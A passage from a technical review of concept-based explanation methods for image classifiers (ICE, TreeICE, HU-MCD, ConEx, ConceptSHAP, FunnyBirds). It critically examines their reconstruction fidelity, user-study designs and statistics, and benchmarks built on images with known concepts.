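The idea answers a well-known objection to explaining neural networks after the fact. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on models that are interpretable from the start. Zhang and colleagues reply that deep learning can still discover the features for such a model, provided that someone can tell what the features are. Mutahar and Miller offer a similar choice with TreeICE, where a user can train the tree on the true labels instead of the network's predictions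 and use it as a classifier in its own right. They write that the CNN can then "be thrown away", though the tree still needs the CNN's convolutional layers to compute the concept scores.

ICE has the same limitation. Deploying the surrogate makes the last step of the calculation transparent, but that step was already the simplest part of the network. The layers that turn pixels into the feature map are as opaque as before, and a user can understand a concept score only if the prototype images show what produces it. If the original network supplies the five candidate classes, the deployed model still depends on it. A user looking at one class sees a short list of concepts, but with 30 concepts for each of 1,000 classes, the whole system has 30,000 concept vectors, nearly 15 times the number of channels in the layer.

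A loss of 3% in average accuracy may be acceptable for sorting holiday photographs but not in medicine, where the demand for explanations is strongest. The average also doesn't show which images account for the loss. Concepts fitted to the usual appearance of a class will probably reconstruct unusual examples worst.

### Good reconstruction and meaningful concepts

NMF minimises the error in the activations, but the fidelity test measures the error in the output, and a small error in the activations can cause a large one in the output. In the worked example, the residuals make up only about 6% of the summed squares of the activations (2.5 out of 40), yet half the labels change. A large error in the activations can also leave the output unchanged. ResNet50's last layer has 2,048 channels, but the network has only 1,000 logits, so the activations can change along at least 1,048 independent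 directions without affecting any logit. Errors at different positions can also cancel out in average pooling.

Fel and colleagues measured relative reconstruction error, where 0 is perfect, for the last layer of ResNet50 on ten ImageNet classes. The error was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. The methods rank in the same order as in ICE's fidelity test, but even the best one missed more than half of the activations by this measure. A classifier can still predict the right label from such a reconstruction if much of the feature map has little effect on its output.

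A concept may therefore help rebuild activations without contributing to the decision. Fel and colleagues give the example of grass in pictures of St Bernards. The network may represent grass strongly, so any good reconstruction needs it, even if the network doesn't rely on it to recognise the dog. The weights PW are meant to distinguish such concepts from those that affect the decision, but a fidelity score doesn't show how much each concept contributed.

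A more basic problem is that many different sets of concepts can produce the same reconstruction. In the worked example, one could replace the concepts (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) with (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1). The first image then scores 2 and 0, and the second scores 1 and 2.5. These numbers are all non-negative, as NMF requires, and the rebuilt vectors are still (2, 2, 2) and (3.5, 1, 3.5). Label fidelity and relative error can't change, since they depend only on the rebuilt vectors. But the explanation of the first image changes from two concepts with equal scores to a single concept. High fidelity is therefore evidence for the concepts as a group, but only very weak evidence for any one of them.

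Squires and Ravikumar treat this as a problem of identifiability, the question of when data determine the hidden causes that produced them. They show with a small example that two models can generate identical distributions of activations and still assign different concepts to the same activation vector. Only additional assumptions about the concepts, not more images, could settle which model is right. The ambiguity also affects experiments that change a concept, because "removing the first concept" will alter the activations differently under each model.

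It is less clear how much this affects NMF in practice. Akpudo, Gao and colleagues (2025) object in *TraNCE* that NMF starts from random numbers and returns different factors on every run. Fel and colleagues measured a related kind of instability by extracting concepts from different subsets of the images, pairing the most similar concept vectors and computing the distance between them. On ResNet50, the instability score was 0.08 for k-means, 0.14 for NMF and 0.38 for PCA. By this measure, NMF's concepts are fairly reproducible, while PCA, which has the best fidelity of the three, is the least stable. However, stability doesn't prove that the concepts are the right ones, since an algorithm can repeat the same arbitrary choice.

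Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation for why PCA reconstructs feature maps well but doesn't yield good concepts. They imagine a layer with one direction for "mouth" and another for "eyes", in which only positive values represent anything, because of ReLU. PCA measures from the mean of the data instead of from zero, so one of its directions can point towards negative values, which represent nothing. Cluster centres do lie in sensible directions from zero, but two clusters may lie in the same direction and give the same concept twice. NMF's vectors start at zero and cover the data with fewer directions. The argument is plausible, but it rests on a drawing with invented data points and assumes that mouth and eyes are separate directions in the network. Their user study provides better evidence, since participants recognised PCA's concepts least often.

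Akpudo and colleagues conclude that fidelity alone isn't enough. *Coherentice* (Akpudo, Gao and colleagues, 2024) had already extended ICE with a measure of how consistent its concepts are, and TraNCE combines a similar measure with fidelity in a single "Faith" score. Akpudo and colleagues also criticise percentage errors in general, because outliers and very small true values can distort them. This criticism applies less to ICE's formula than to the usual average of percentages, because ICE divides the total error by the total score, so one image with a logit near zero can't dominate the result.

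Akpudo and colleagues also criticise the form of the reconstruction. They argue that activations have a curved structure that no sum of fixed vectors can capture, particularly when the classes are as similar as bird species. They therefore replace NMF with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and rebuilds it non-linearly. This may well reconstruct the activations better, but the derivation of PW requires the rebuilt map to be a plain sum of concepts. With a non-linear decoder, the effect of one concept on the logit generally depends on all the others, so no constant weight describes it exactly. ICE's linear reconstruction is cruder, but it lets a person check the explanation by addition.

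That check covers only the part of the prediction that the concepts rebuild. ICE displays prototype images, scores and weights, but not the residual U. In the worked example, a user who asked why the first image was labelled A would see two concepts contributing 2 and 1 to a class score of 3. The network's actual score for A was 4, and the same two concepts give 3.6 to class B. The explanation for A would therefore come from a surrogate that predicts B. The formula already contains the missing amount, ūW, so an explanation could list it in an extra row labelled "not explained", which here would be 1 out of 4.

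## The ICE user study: matching and naming concepts, and its later uses

A reconstruction can preserve a network's predictions even if nobody can tell what its concepts show. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a user study of NMF, k-means clustering and PCA, the three methods they had compared for fidelity. Participants matched concepts to images, named them and rated their satisfaction with the explanations. The researchers expected NMF's concepts to be the easiest to interpret.

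### The matching task

In each question, participants saw a photograph with one region highlighted and, beside it, five rows of prototype images. Each row showed one concept of the same class in five photographs. Participants chose the row that the highlighted region most likely belonged to, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

To make the questions, Zhang and colleagues drew 20 classes at random from each dataset and computed ten concepts per class. They used the five concepts with the highest weights as candidates and picked one at random as the target. They took the photograph from the 10% of test images in which the target concept scored highest. This kept out images that don't contain the concept, such as a picture of a dog's upper half when the concept is its tail. It also limits the results to clear examples, leaving out the 90% of images in which the concept scored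 lower.

Five of the 20 questions served as training, and participants could look back at them during the 15 test questions. They also described each candidate concept in one or two words. At the end they filled in a survey about the explanations.

Zhang and colleagues recruited the 157 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They paid each person $5 for about half an hour, plus $1 for high accuracy. They randomly assigned participants to nine groups, and each person saw concepts from only one method on one pairing of network and dataset. The pairings were ResNet50 with ImageNet, Inception-V3 with ImageNet, and ResNet50 with CUB, a dataset of bird photographs.

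### Comparing descriptions by their word vectors

Participants wrote their own descriptions because a list of labels could make concepts look more interpretable than they are. Someone who doesn't know what a concept shows can still pick the closest label. Zhang and colleagues argue that such a task would measure how well people tell the labels apart instead of how well they interpret the concept.

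Free text is harder to score, since "beak" and "bill" are different words for the same thing. The researchers used GloVe, a published table that gives each word a vector, computed from how often words occur near one another in a large body of text. Words that appear in similar contexts have vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two descriptions a and b is

cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

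and equals 1 when the vectors point the same way. Description similarity is the average of this number over all pairs of participants who described the same concept. Suppose that two people write "beak" and a third writes "nose", and that the cosine between these words is 0.4 (an invented value). The three pairs score 1, 0.4 and 0.4, so the description similarity is 0.6.

With this measure, nobody has to decide which words count as synonyms, as someone had to in the ACE study. However, words with opposite meanings often occur in similar contexts, so "black" and "white" have similar vectors, and two people who disagree about a concept's colour may still get a high score. The measure also has no natural zero point, because people who look at birds will write related words such as "wing", "head" and "feathers" even when they have entirely different concepts in mind. Nor does agreement between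 people show that their words fit the pictures. Later work checks this by scoring descriptions against images.

### Which differences were large enough

The table gives the averages for the nine groups. Confidence is the participants' own rating of how sure they were.

| Network and images | Method | Matching accuracy | Description similarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | NMF | 74.4% | 0.59 | 77.7% |
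| | Clustering | 66.3% | 0.56 | 75.6% |
| | PCA | 37.8% | 0.52 | 78.3% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | NMF | 62.6% | 0.57 | 69.3% |
| | Clustering | 44.8% | 0.53 | 75.1% |
| | PCA | 40.0% | 0.49 | 76.0% |
| ResNet50, CUB | NMF | 81.1% | 0.70 | 79.5% |
| | Clustering | 78.6% | 0.70 | 75.0% |
| | PCA | 57.0% | 0.59 | 61.1% |

NMF had the highest matching accuracy in all three scenarios. Its lead over PCA was statistically significant in each (p < 0.001), but its lead over clustering was significant only for Inception-V3 (p = 0.019). Clustering beat PCA in both ResNet50 scenarios but not on Inception-V3 (p = 0.754). Zhang and colleagues nevertheless write, without qualification, that clustering is more interpretable than PCA.

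The methods differed significantly in description similarity only on CUB, where NMF and clustering both scored 0.70 and PCA scored 0.59. On ImageNet, they ranked in the same order as in the matching task, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.131 and 0.064).

Zhang and colleagues conclude that NMF's concepts are more interpretable than PCA's and at least as interpretable as those from clustering. The results support the comparison with PCA well. PCA had the best fidelity of the three, so a method can rebuild a network's outputs accurately from concepts that people struggle to recognise.

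The comparison with clustering is less certain, because a non-significant difference doesn't show that two methods are equal. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, the reported p-value is 0.159 after a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons to guard against chance findings. There were three comparisons, so the uncorrected value was about 0.053. With an average of 17 people per group before exclusions, the study could easily fail to detect a real advantage of eight points.

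### Who stayed in the sample and what they judged

Zhang and colleagues excluded participants who scored below 20%, the chance level. The rule is meant to remove people who paid no attention, but someone who guesses on all 15 questions has only a 40% chance of getting fewer than three right and being excluded. The guessers who remain average about 27%, which makes PCA's scores of 37.8% and 40.0% on ImageNet look less impressive.

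The rule can also remove careful participants who saw nothing recognisable in the concepts. Such participants would be most common in the groups with the worst concepts, so the exclusions probably improved PCA's results more than NMF's. The true gap between the two methods may be larger than the one in the table. A separate attention check would have avoided this problem because it wouldn't depend on the result being measured.

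The p-values account for the chance that other participants would have answered differently, but not for the uncertainty from the choice of concepts. Each method's score also depends on 15 questions, from 15 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The target concepts and photographs differed between methods, so one method's questions may have been easier. More participants wouldn't fix this if they all answered the same 15 questions.

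### Matching by appearance

Zhang and colleagues took the idea of "task prediction" from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018). The assumption is that people who can predict a model's output better understand how it works. In the matching task, however, participants predict which concept the factorisation has assigned to a region, not the network's output for an image.

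Participants may be able to match concepts by visual resemblance alone. If the highlighted region and one of the rows both show brown fur, participants can match the two without knowing what the concept means or whether it affects the classification. A program that sorted image regions by colour, without using the network, could produce concepts that people match very well. The objection to ready-made labels also applies, because a participant who is unsure can still choose the closest of five rows.

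A correct match is still useful evidence that a concept's prototypes have something visible in common with a new example and that the other four concepts look different. This is a harder requirement than the one in ACE's intruder test.

Wrong answers are more ambiguous, because a participant may fail when the target concept has no visible pattern or when two of the five rows show the same pattern. The descriptions could help distinguish these cases, since people would give duplicate concepts the same clear name. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) uses several tasks for a similar purpose. Its 72 participants each answered 18 questions, in which they had to find the intruder among five images, choose an image to go with four examples of a concept, or name a concept in one or two words.

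The study also doesn't show whether people who could tell five concepts apart could do the same with the 30 that ICE needed to keep the loss of accuracy small, when several might show slightly different parts of the same head. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) studies the length of explanations more directly. Participants received explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, had to recognise the concepts in a photograph, and then predicted the model's output.

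### Satisfaction without understanding

The closing survey used the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. Hoffman and colleagues define explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel they understand the system. They collected possible statements from research on explanation, such as "This explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works is satisfying", and asked 35 specialists at a research meeting which were essential. The statements were consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha of 0.86, where 1 is the maximum).

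The evidence that the scale distinguishes good explanations from bad ones was much weaker. Eight volunteers rated good and deliberately poor explanations of things such as cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the poor ones 30.00, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.08). Hoffman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the scale is valid.

In the ICE study, participants' ratings differed little between methods, even when their results on the matching task differed clearly. On ResNet50 with ImageNet, participants matched almost twice as many of NMF's concepts as PCA's, yet they rated both methods 3.8 for sufficient detail and 3.7 for completeness on a five-point scale. On Inception-V3, they rated PCA slightly higher than NMF for understanding (3.8 against 3.5) and satisfaction (3.7 against 3.4).

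Across four survey questions and three scenarios, only one of the twelve comparisons was significant. Participants who saw the bird concepts were more satisfied with clustering than with PCA (4.1 against 3.0). This result is weak evidence, since twelve independent tests would produce at least one false alarm almost half the time.

Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy on ImageNet. For ResNet50, the PCA group reported 78.3% confidence, the highest of the three groups, but got 37.8% of the matches right. Confidence followed accuracy only on CUB, where it was significantly lower for PCA than for NMF.

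The study design probably explains part of this. Each participant saw only one method and had nothing to compare it with. Also, Hoffman and colleagues intended the scale for people who had already worked with the system being explained, but these participants had only matched pictures. People can't easily judge whether an explanation of a classifier is complete without seeing what the classifier does.

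Zhang and colleagues included the survey because people are unlikely to use explanations they consider poor, even if they are easy to interpret. This is a reasonable argument for measuring satisfaction, but not for treating it as a sign of understanding. The warning in the title of *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) applies to both parts of the study, because matching is a proxy for the real use of an explanation and satisfaction is a subjective measure.

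### TreeICE: predicting the class

Mutahar and Miller added the network's predictions to the task when they compared TreeICE with ICE. Both methods find concepts in the same way, so the study compared how they present them. ICE lists weighted concepts for each class, while TreeICE uses a tree that branches at each step on whether the image is similar to a concept.

Participants saw a photograph of a bird and an explanation covering four species, and had to predict which species the network would choose. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers chose four species after a pilot test, because fewer made the task too easy and more made it quite difficult. They used birds because few people can identify the species without help. After the first training example, they also checked that participants understood they were predicting an AI model's answer.

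Each person completed three training examples and six test questions with only one of the methods. Mutahar and Miller collected 102 responses on Mechanical Turk and kept 35 for each method, 70 in total. They removed responses that were incomplete or took less than ten minutes, which is safer than excluding people for low accuracy.

Participants correctly predicted 74.7% of the network's answers with the decision tree and 62.8% with ICE's linear explanation. The difference was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.02), which checks only whether the tree is better. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value to 0.04, still below 0.05. Both groups took about the same time.

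The tree was easier to use, although its average fidelity to the network was about ten points lower than ICE's. A linear explanation with many concepts requires people to judge and weigh each one and add up the results for every species, while a tree requires only a few decisions. The difference in fidelity was probably smaller in the user study, because participants worked with four species and 15 concepts, and both surrogates performed best with few species.

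The experiment had no group that saw only ordinary photographs of the four species, so the difference between 25% and 62.8% can't be credited to the concept weights. The network classified almost every bird correctly in the computational tests, so participants could often succeed by choosing the species whose pictures looked most like the test image. This weakens the claim that either explanation taught participants how the network works, but not the comparison between the two formats.

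Confidence rose with accuracy this time, from 3.3 out of 5 for ICE to 3.9 for TreeICE. This may be because participants saw the correct answer after each test question and could tell how well they were doing. TreeICE also scored higher on all five items of the satisfaction survey, which now included a question on trust, but only the differences in satisfaction and sufficient detail were significant (p = 0.02 for both). Trust ratings hardly differed between the methods (p = 0.55).

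### HU-MCD: recognisable and distinct concepts

Grobrügge and colleagues reused the matching task and added ways to tell a meaningless concept from a duplicate. They compared HU-MCD with ACE and MCD on ResNet50 and ten ImageNet classes. Each of the 41 participants, recruited through the research platform Prolific, answered one question per method for five of the classes, in random order.

The questions followed the ICE design, with one highlighted region and five candidate concepts from the same class. This time the five candidates were chosen at random from the ten most influential concepts, and each was represented by ten prototypes. Participants could choose up to three candidates, or none if nothing fitted. They also marked which concepts they found recognisable and described only those in one or two words.

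Grobrügge and colleagues computed description similarity as in the ICE study, but also between different concepts of the same class. A good set of concepts should have high similarity within each concept, because people agree on what it is, and low similarity between concepts, because they use different words for different things. (The paper calls these measures "inner-concept" and "intra-concept" similarity, which is confusing because "intra" means "within".)

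| | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching accuracy | 70.24% | 42.93% | 31.22% |
| Recognisable concepts | 67.12% | 45.66% | 50.34% |
| Similarity within concepts | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity between concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

HU-MCD was significantly better than both other methods on every measure. The results for MCD show why HU-MCD's additions are useful. Participants recognised half of MCD's concepts, more than for ACE, but matched fewer than a third correctly. Their descriptions of different concepts were almost as similar as their descriptions of the same concept (0.38 against 0.41). Grobrügge and colleagues explain that MCD's concepts for a class often resemble one another, so people can recognise each one but can't tell them apart.

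They checked this by counting a concept only if a participant recognised it and described it differently from the other candidates. The share fell by about 12 points for MCD, to 38.43%, but by 6 points for HU-MCD, to 61.03%. ACE's share was 37.83%, close to MCD's.

The similarity between descriptions of different concepts also provides the baseline that the ICE study lacked. If that similarity is already 0.28 to 0.38, a value of 0.5 within a concept is less impressive than it looks. We can't apply these baselines directly to the ICE results, because the classes differed and ICE participants had to describe every candidate, whereas HU-MCD participants skipped the concepts they didn't recognise. Similarity within concepts in the HU-MCD study therefore leaves out a method's worst failures and has to be read together with the share of recognisable concepts.

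Participants could choose several candidates per question, but each answer was evidently marked either right or wrong, because the accuracies correspond exactly to 144, 88 and 64 correct answers out of 205 (five from each of the 41 participants per method). Grobrügge and colleagues don't say whether a choice of three candidates counted as right if it included the target. If it did, someone who always picked three at random would average 60%, far above the 20% they give as the chance level and use to exclude participants.

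HU-MCD's lead may also come more from its segmentation model, SAM, than from what the network has learned. Grobrügge and colleagues attribute the clearer concepts to SAM, which learned from human-drawn outlines. HU-MCD shows cleanly cut-out objects and parts, whereas MCD marks blocks on the coarse grid of a feature map. A sharp outline can make a concept easier to match even if the network responds to it no more strongly. Showing the same concepts with both kinds of outline would separate the effect of the display from that of the concepts.

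### ConEx: the same protocol a year later

Elisha and colleagues repeated this protocol with 58 participants to compare ConEx with ACE and MCD, again on ResNet50 and ImageNet.

| | ConEx | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching accuracy | 72.13% | 58.47% | 34.32% |
| Recognisable concepts | 70.48% | 49.51% | 62.28% |
| Similarity within concepts | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Similarity between concepts | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

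ConEx came first on all four measures, but the order of the other two methods depended on the measure, which a ranking by matching accuracy alone would hide. Participants matched ACE's concepts far more accurately than MCD's, yet they found more of MCD's concepts recognisable. The gap between the two kinds of description similarity was about the same for ACE (0.07) and MCD (0.08).

ACE's accuracy was over 15 points higher than in the HU-MCD study, even though both studies used the same network and nearly the same questions. The difference must come from the classes, the participants or implementation details. We therefore can't tell from ConEx's 72% and HU-MCD's 70% which method has the clearer concepts, and we can't compare either figure with the 74% for NMF in the ICE study.

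The reported p-values are hard to reconcile with the averages. Elisha and colleagues report p = 0.028 for a 24-point difference in accuracy between ACE and MCD. Grobrügge and colleagues had reported p = 0.029 for a 12-point difference with fewer participants. A difference twice as large in a bigger sample should normally produce a much smaller p-value. Several other p-values in the two papers are also nearly identical, such as 0.4143 and 0.4133 for the similarity within concepts of ACE and MCD, although the averages changed.

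The description of the design is also inconsistent. Elisha and colleagues describe five classes, three methods and ten samples for each combination, which makes 150 samples, but they report 300, the correct total for the ten classes in the HU-MCD study. The three accuracies also don't correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 290, the expected total for 58 people answering five questions per method, though skipped questions could explain this. None of this shows that the averages are wrong, but the significance tests add little support until someone clarifies the tests.

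In a further survey, participants rated ConEx's concept sets for ten ImageNet classes on a ten-point scale. The averages were 8.3 for clarity, 7.9 for meaningfulness and 8.5 for how well the concepts fitted the class. The survey included no other method for comparison. The score for fit is unsurprising, because ConEx starts from attributes that the language model GPT-4o lists for each class, and an attribute such as a golden retriever's "floppy ears" fits the class whether or not the network uses it.

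The HU-MCD and ConEx user studies both borrowed ICE's matching task, but neither tested ICE itself. We can't infer ICE's performance from MCD's poor matching results, because MCD forms its concepts by a different kind of clustering followed by PCA. These studies therefore don't test how ICE's NMF concepts compare with the newer ones on the same images and with the same participants.

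## ConceptSHAP and FunnyBirds: completeness scores and images with known concepts

Nobody has a list of the concepts that a network trained on ImageNet uses. Researchers can still compare an explanation with the network's outputs or with what people see in the images. To get something close to such a list, they can generate images in which a few known concepts determine the class, train a network on them, and check whether the explanation method finds those concepts.

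In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) tested their own method on images with known concepts. They also proposed completeness, a score for how much of a network's performance a set of concepts accounts for, and ConceptSHAP, which divides that score among the concepts.

### Completeness

Completeness measures how accurately one can predict the class from concept scores alone. At each position of the feature map, Yeh and colleagues multiply the activation vector by each concept vector, set products below a threshold to zero and rescale the rest. They discard small products because these only show that the region doesn't resemble the concept.

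A small learned network g then turns the concept scores back into a feature map, and the remaining layers of the original network turn this map into a prediction. In the experiments, g has two layers and 500 hidden units. The formula compares the resulting accuracy with the network's own:

completeness = (accuracy from concept scores − a) / (accuracy of the network − a)

where a is the accuracy of random guessing. If a network is right on 90% of images from ten equally common classes, guessing gives 10%. An accuracy of 82% from the concept scores would then mean a completeness of (82 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.9.

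ICE rebuilds the feature map by multiplying scores and concept vectors, without training on the output. ConceptSHAP trains g to give correct predictions, so g can use any information in the scores, including information that the concept vectors represent indirectly. Yeh and colleagues keep the network's later layers fixed so that the completeness score still depends on the network under study, and because training only g takes less computation.

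Like ICE's accuracy figures, the formula counts correct labels rather than agreement with the network, so g could in principle correct some of the network's errors and push completeness above 1.

Yeh and colleagues use an example from logic to show why concepts need to be judged as a set. Suppose each of several concepts is present in half the images, independently of the others, and the network answers "yes" if an odd number are present. Anyone who knows about all but one of the concepts can still only guess the answer, so completeness is 0. Adding the last concept raises completeness to 1.

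### Dividing the score among concepts

ConceptSHAP adapts the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. For a set of m concepts, the importance of concept i is

s_i = Σ_S [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [η(S with i) − η(S)]

where η is completeness, S runs over all subsets that don't contain i, and |S| is the number of concepts in S. In other words, one adds the concepts in every possible order, records how much completeness rises when concept i joins, and takes the average.

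Suppose "beak" alone has a completeness of 0.5, "wing" alone has 0.3, and both together have 0.9. "Beak" adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 if it comes second, so its importance is the average, 0.55. "Wing" adds 0.3 or 0.4, so its importance is 0.35. The two importance values sum to 0.9.

The Shapley value is the only rule with four properties that Yeh and colleagues consider desirable. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable concepts get equal shares, a concept that never adds anything gets zero, and when two completeness scores are combined in a weighted sum, each concept's shares combine with the same weights. Equal sharing is awkward when the list contains duplicates. If "beak" and "bill" are the same concept and either alone gives 0.9, each receives 0.45. A concept's importance therefore depends on which other concepts the algorithm found.

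Each added concept doubles the number of subsets. Yeh and colleagues kept 53 concepts for a network that classifies photographs of 50 kinds of animals. Those concepts form about nine quadrillion subsets, so the researchers estimated the Shapley values by regression.

ConceptSHAP doesn't measure how strongly a concept moves the output. Yeh and colleagues also explained a network that scores how positive film reviews are. When they appended typical phrases from a harshly negative concept to the reviews, the average output fell from 0.516 to 0.103. Phrases from a milder negative concept lowered it only to 0.364, yet that concept had the higher ConceptSHAP value (0.306 against 0.280). Yeh and colleagues suggest that the milder concept may help to detect weakly negative reviews that the harsher one doesn't explain.

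### Fifteen shapes, of which five matter

To test explanations against known concepts, Yeh and colleagues generated images in which each of 15 shapes appears with a probability of one half, in a random colour and position. The network has to predict 15 yes-or-no labels, which depend only on the first five shapes. For example, one label is "yes" whenever shape 3 is present, and another is "yes" when exactly one of shapes 2 and 3 is present. A good explanation method should return only the first five shapes.

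Twenty graduate students with some knowledge of machine learning took part in the user study. For each concept, they saw the ten image regions closest to the concept vector and chose the most common and coherent shape from the list of 15. Each student judged five concepts from each of two randomly chosen methods, and eight students judged each method. Yeh and colleagues counted how many of the five relevant shapes a student named, and how many answers matched the most common answer to the same question.

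| Method | Relevant shapes named (of 5) | Answers matching the most common one (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| PCA | 3.88 | 4.38 |
| k-means | 3.75 | 4.75 |
| ACE with image patches | 3.00 | 4.63 |
| ACE with segments | 2.75 | 4.75 |

Someone who picked shapes at random would name about 1.5 relevant ones, so all the methods did better than chance.

The two ACE rows are the most useful result for judging other user studies. Students agreed almost perfectly on what ACE's concepts showed, yet they named only about three of the five shapes that mattered. ACE returned the same shape more than once. K-means returned a shape unrelated to the labels, and one PCA concept showed two shapes in all ten regions. The user studies of ACE and ICE treat high agreement between people as a sign of success, but it would not have revealed a repeated or irrelevant shape.

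A measure that doesn't use human judges gave a similar ranking. It is the accuracy of using a threshold on the concept score to separate images that contain a shape from those that don't. The new method reached 0.98, compared with 0.74 to 0.88 for ACE, k-means and PCA.

The comparison favours the new method because its training searches for concept vectors that help predict the labels, and the labels depend on exactly the five shapes that count as correct. PCA and k-means use only the activations. Every method also had to return five concepts, the true number, which a user of a real network wouldn't know. The perfect score therefore shows that the search works when its assumptions hold, but with eight judges per method it gives little evidence of how often those assumptions would fail.

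### Captions that the network could read or ignore

Kim and colleagues had already tested TCAV with a planted cue. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption into each, such as "cab" at the bottom of a picture of a cab. They trained four networks on versions of this dataset with different amounts of noise in the captions. Without noise, the caption always named the right class. At 30% noise, each correct caption had a 30% chance of being replaced by a random word.

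A network could solve the task using the caption, the object, or both. To find out which each network used, Kim and colleagues tested it on photographs without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network must have relied on the object. They then compared this result with the network's TCAV scores for an "image" concept and a "caption" concept.

For cabs, the networks relied mainly on the object at every noise level, and the TCAV score for the image concept was also high. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable, and the TCAV score for the image concept rose with it. Kim and colleagues describe this as a close match, but they give no correlation coefficient and show the comparison for only two of the three classes.

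The experiment also measured what people could learn from heatmaps of the same networks. Fifty participants on Mechanical Turk each saw heatmaps for one network, trained with either no noise or 100% noise, and rated how important the object and the caption were to that network. They correctly identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

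This is strong evidence against using those heatmaps for this purpose, but it isn't a fair comparison of heatmaps and TCAV. No participant saw a TCAV score. Kim and colleagues also specified which two concepts TCAV would compare, whereas a heatmap has to show them without that input.

The ground truth is also approximate, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. The networks had trained only on images with captions, so some of the accuracy lost on images without them could come from the change in format rather than the missing word.

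### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) addresses the problem of unfamiliar images by including altered images in the training data. The dataset contains 50,500 computer-generated pictures of 50 invented bird species. Each species combines five parts, chosen from four types of beak, three of eyes, four of feet, nine of tail and six of wings. The viewpoint, lighting and background objects vary at random. A human expert classified 97.4% of the test pictures correctly.

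The software removes a beak by drawing the scene again without it, so there is no grey patch or gap to paint in. Hesse and colleagues also removed random parts from half of the training pictures. If the remaining parts fitted several species, they counted all of them as correct. A bird without a beak is therefore a normal input for these networks, unlike the masked photographs in most deletion tests.

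Hesse and colleagues compare different kinds of explanation by converting each into an importance value for every part. For a heatmap, they add up the values inside the part's outline. A part counts as important if its value exceeds a threshold, which they choose to balance marking too few parts against marking too many. They then compute three scores from 0 to 1.

Yeh and colleagues defined completeness differently. Here it measures whether the explanation marks enough parts to account for the prediction. If an explanation marks the beak and the tail, the model should predict the same species when only these two parts remain, and a different one when they are removed. The marked parts should also include a set sufficient to identify the species. Half of the score penalises explanations for marking parts or background objects whose removal lowers the logit by less than 5%.

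Correctness measures how well the explanation ranks the parts by importance. Hesse and colleagues remove one part at a time, record the drop in the logit, and compute the rank correlation ρ between these drops and the explanation's importance values. The score is (1 + ρ)/2, averaged over all test images. Suppose an explanation ranks the parts beak, wings, tail, feet, eyes, but the measured order is wings, beak, tail, eyes, feet. Two neighbouring pairs are swapped, so ρ is 0.8 and the score is 0.9. An explanation unrelated to the measured order would score 0.5 on average.

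Contrastivity measures whether the explanation changes when someone asks about a different species. For each bird, Hesse and colleagues choose two other species that each share a different pair of parts with it. If one shares the beak and feet and the other shares the tail and wings, the explanation for the first species should give more weight to the beak and feet, and less to the tail and wings, than the explanation for the second does. The chance score is again 0.5.

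Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods, five of which are shown in the table. BagNet is a network that classifies small image patches separately and adds up the results. ProtoPNet compares patches of a new image with stored patches from the training images. Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients are heatmap methods for ordinary networks.

| Network and explanation | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
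|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, built-in heatmap | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| VGG16, Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| ProtoPNet, stored patches | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

The explanations were consistently weak on correctness. The highest correctness score across all 24 combinations was 0.79, so even good explanations found the relevant parts more reliably than they ranked them. Scores for the same method also varied widely between networks, as the two Grad-CAM rows show.

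ProtoPNet is the closest of these to a concept explanation, because it shows people example patches and presents a new patch as similar to them. Hesse and colleagues used the known outlines to test this similarity on 1,000 patches. Only 510 touched the same part as the example they supposedly resembled, and more than a quarter touched no part of the bird. A user study had already led to a similar conclusion about ProtoPNet, but this test needed no participants.

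In 2026, Elisha and colleagues used FunnyBirds as one test of ConEx's faithfulness. Comparing a new method's scores with those in the table means little unless both come from the same network. In the 2023 tests, just retraining a network changed correctness by up to 0.03 and contrastivity by up to 0.07.

FunnyBirds also tests only part of what ConEx provides. Each explanation is reduced to five importance values, so the scores measure whether the weight falls on the right parts of the bird, but not whether the vector for "yellow beak" responds only to yellow beaks, to anything yellow or to any beak.

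### From generated images to photographs

Hesse and colleagues write that their birds don't reflect all real-world challenges, and they recommend using FunnyBirds alongside tests on natural images. They are more optimistic in their conclusion, where they write that the findings appear to carry over to real data. The evidence is that several results, including the one on ProtoPNet, match earlier work on photographs. They also tried real backgrounds and textured parts, and the results hardly changed because the networks learned to ignore these additions.

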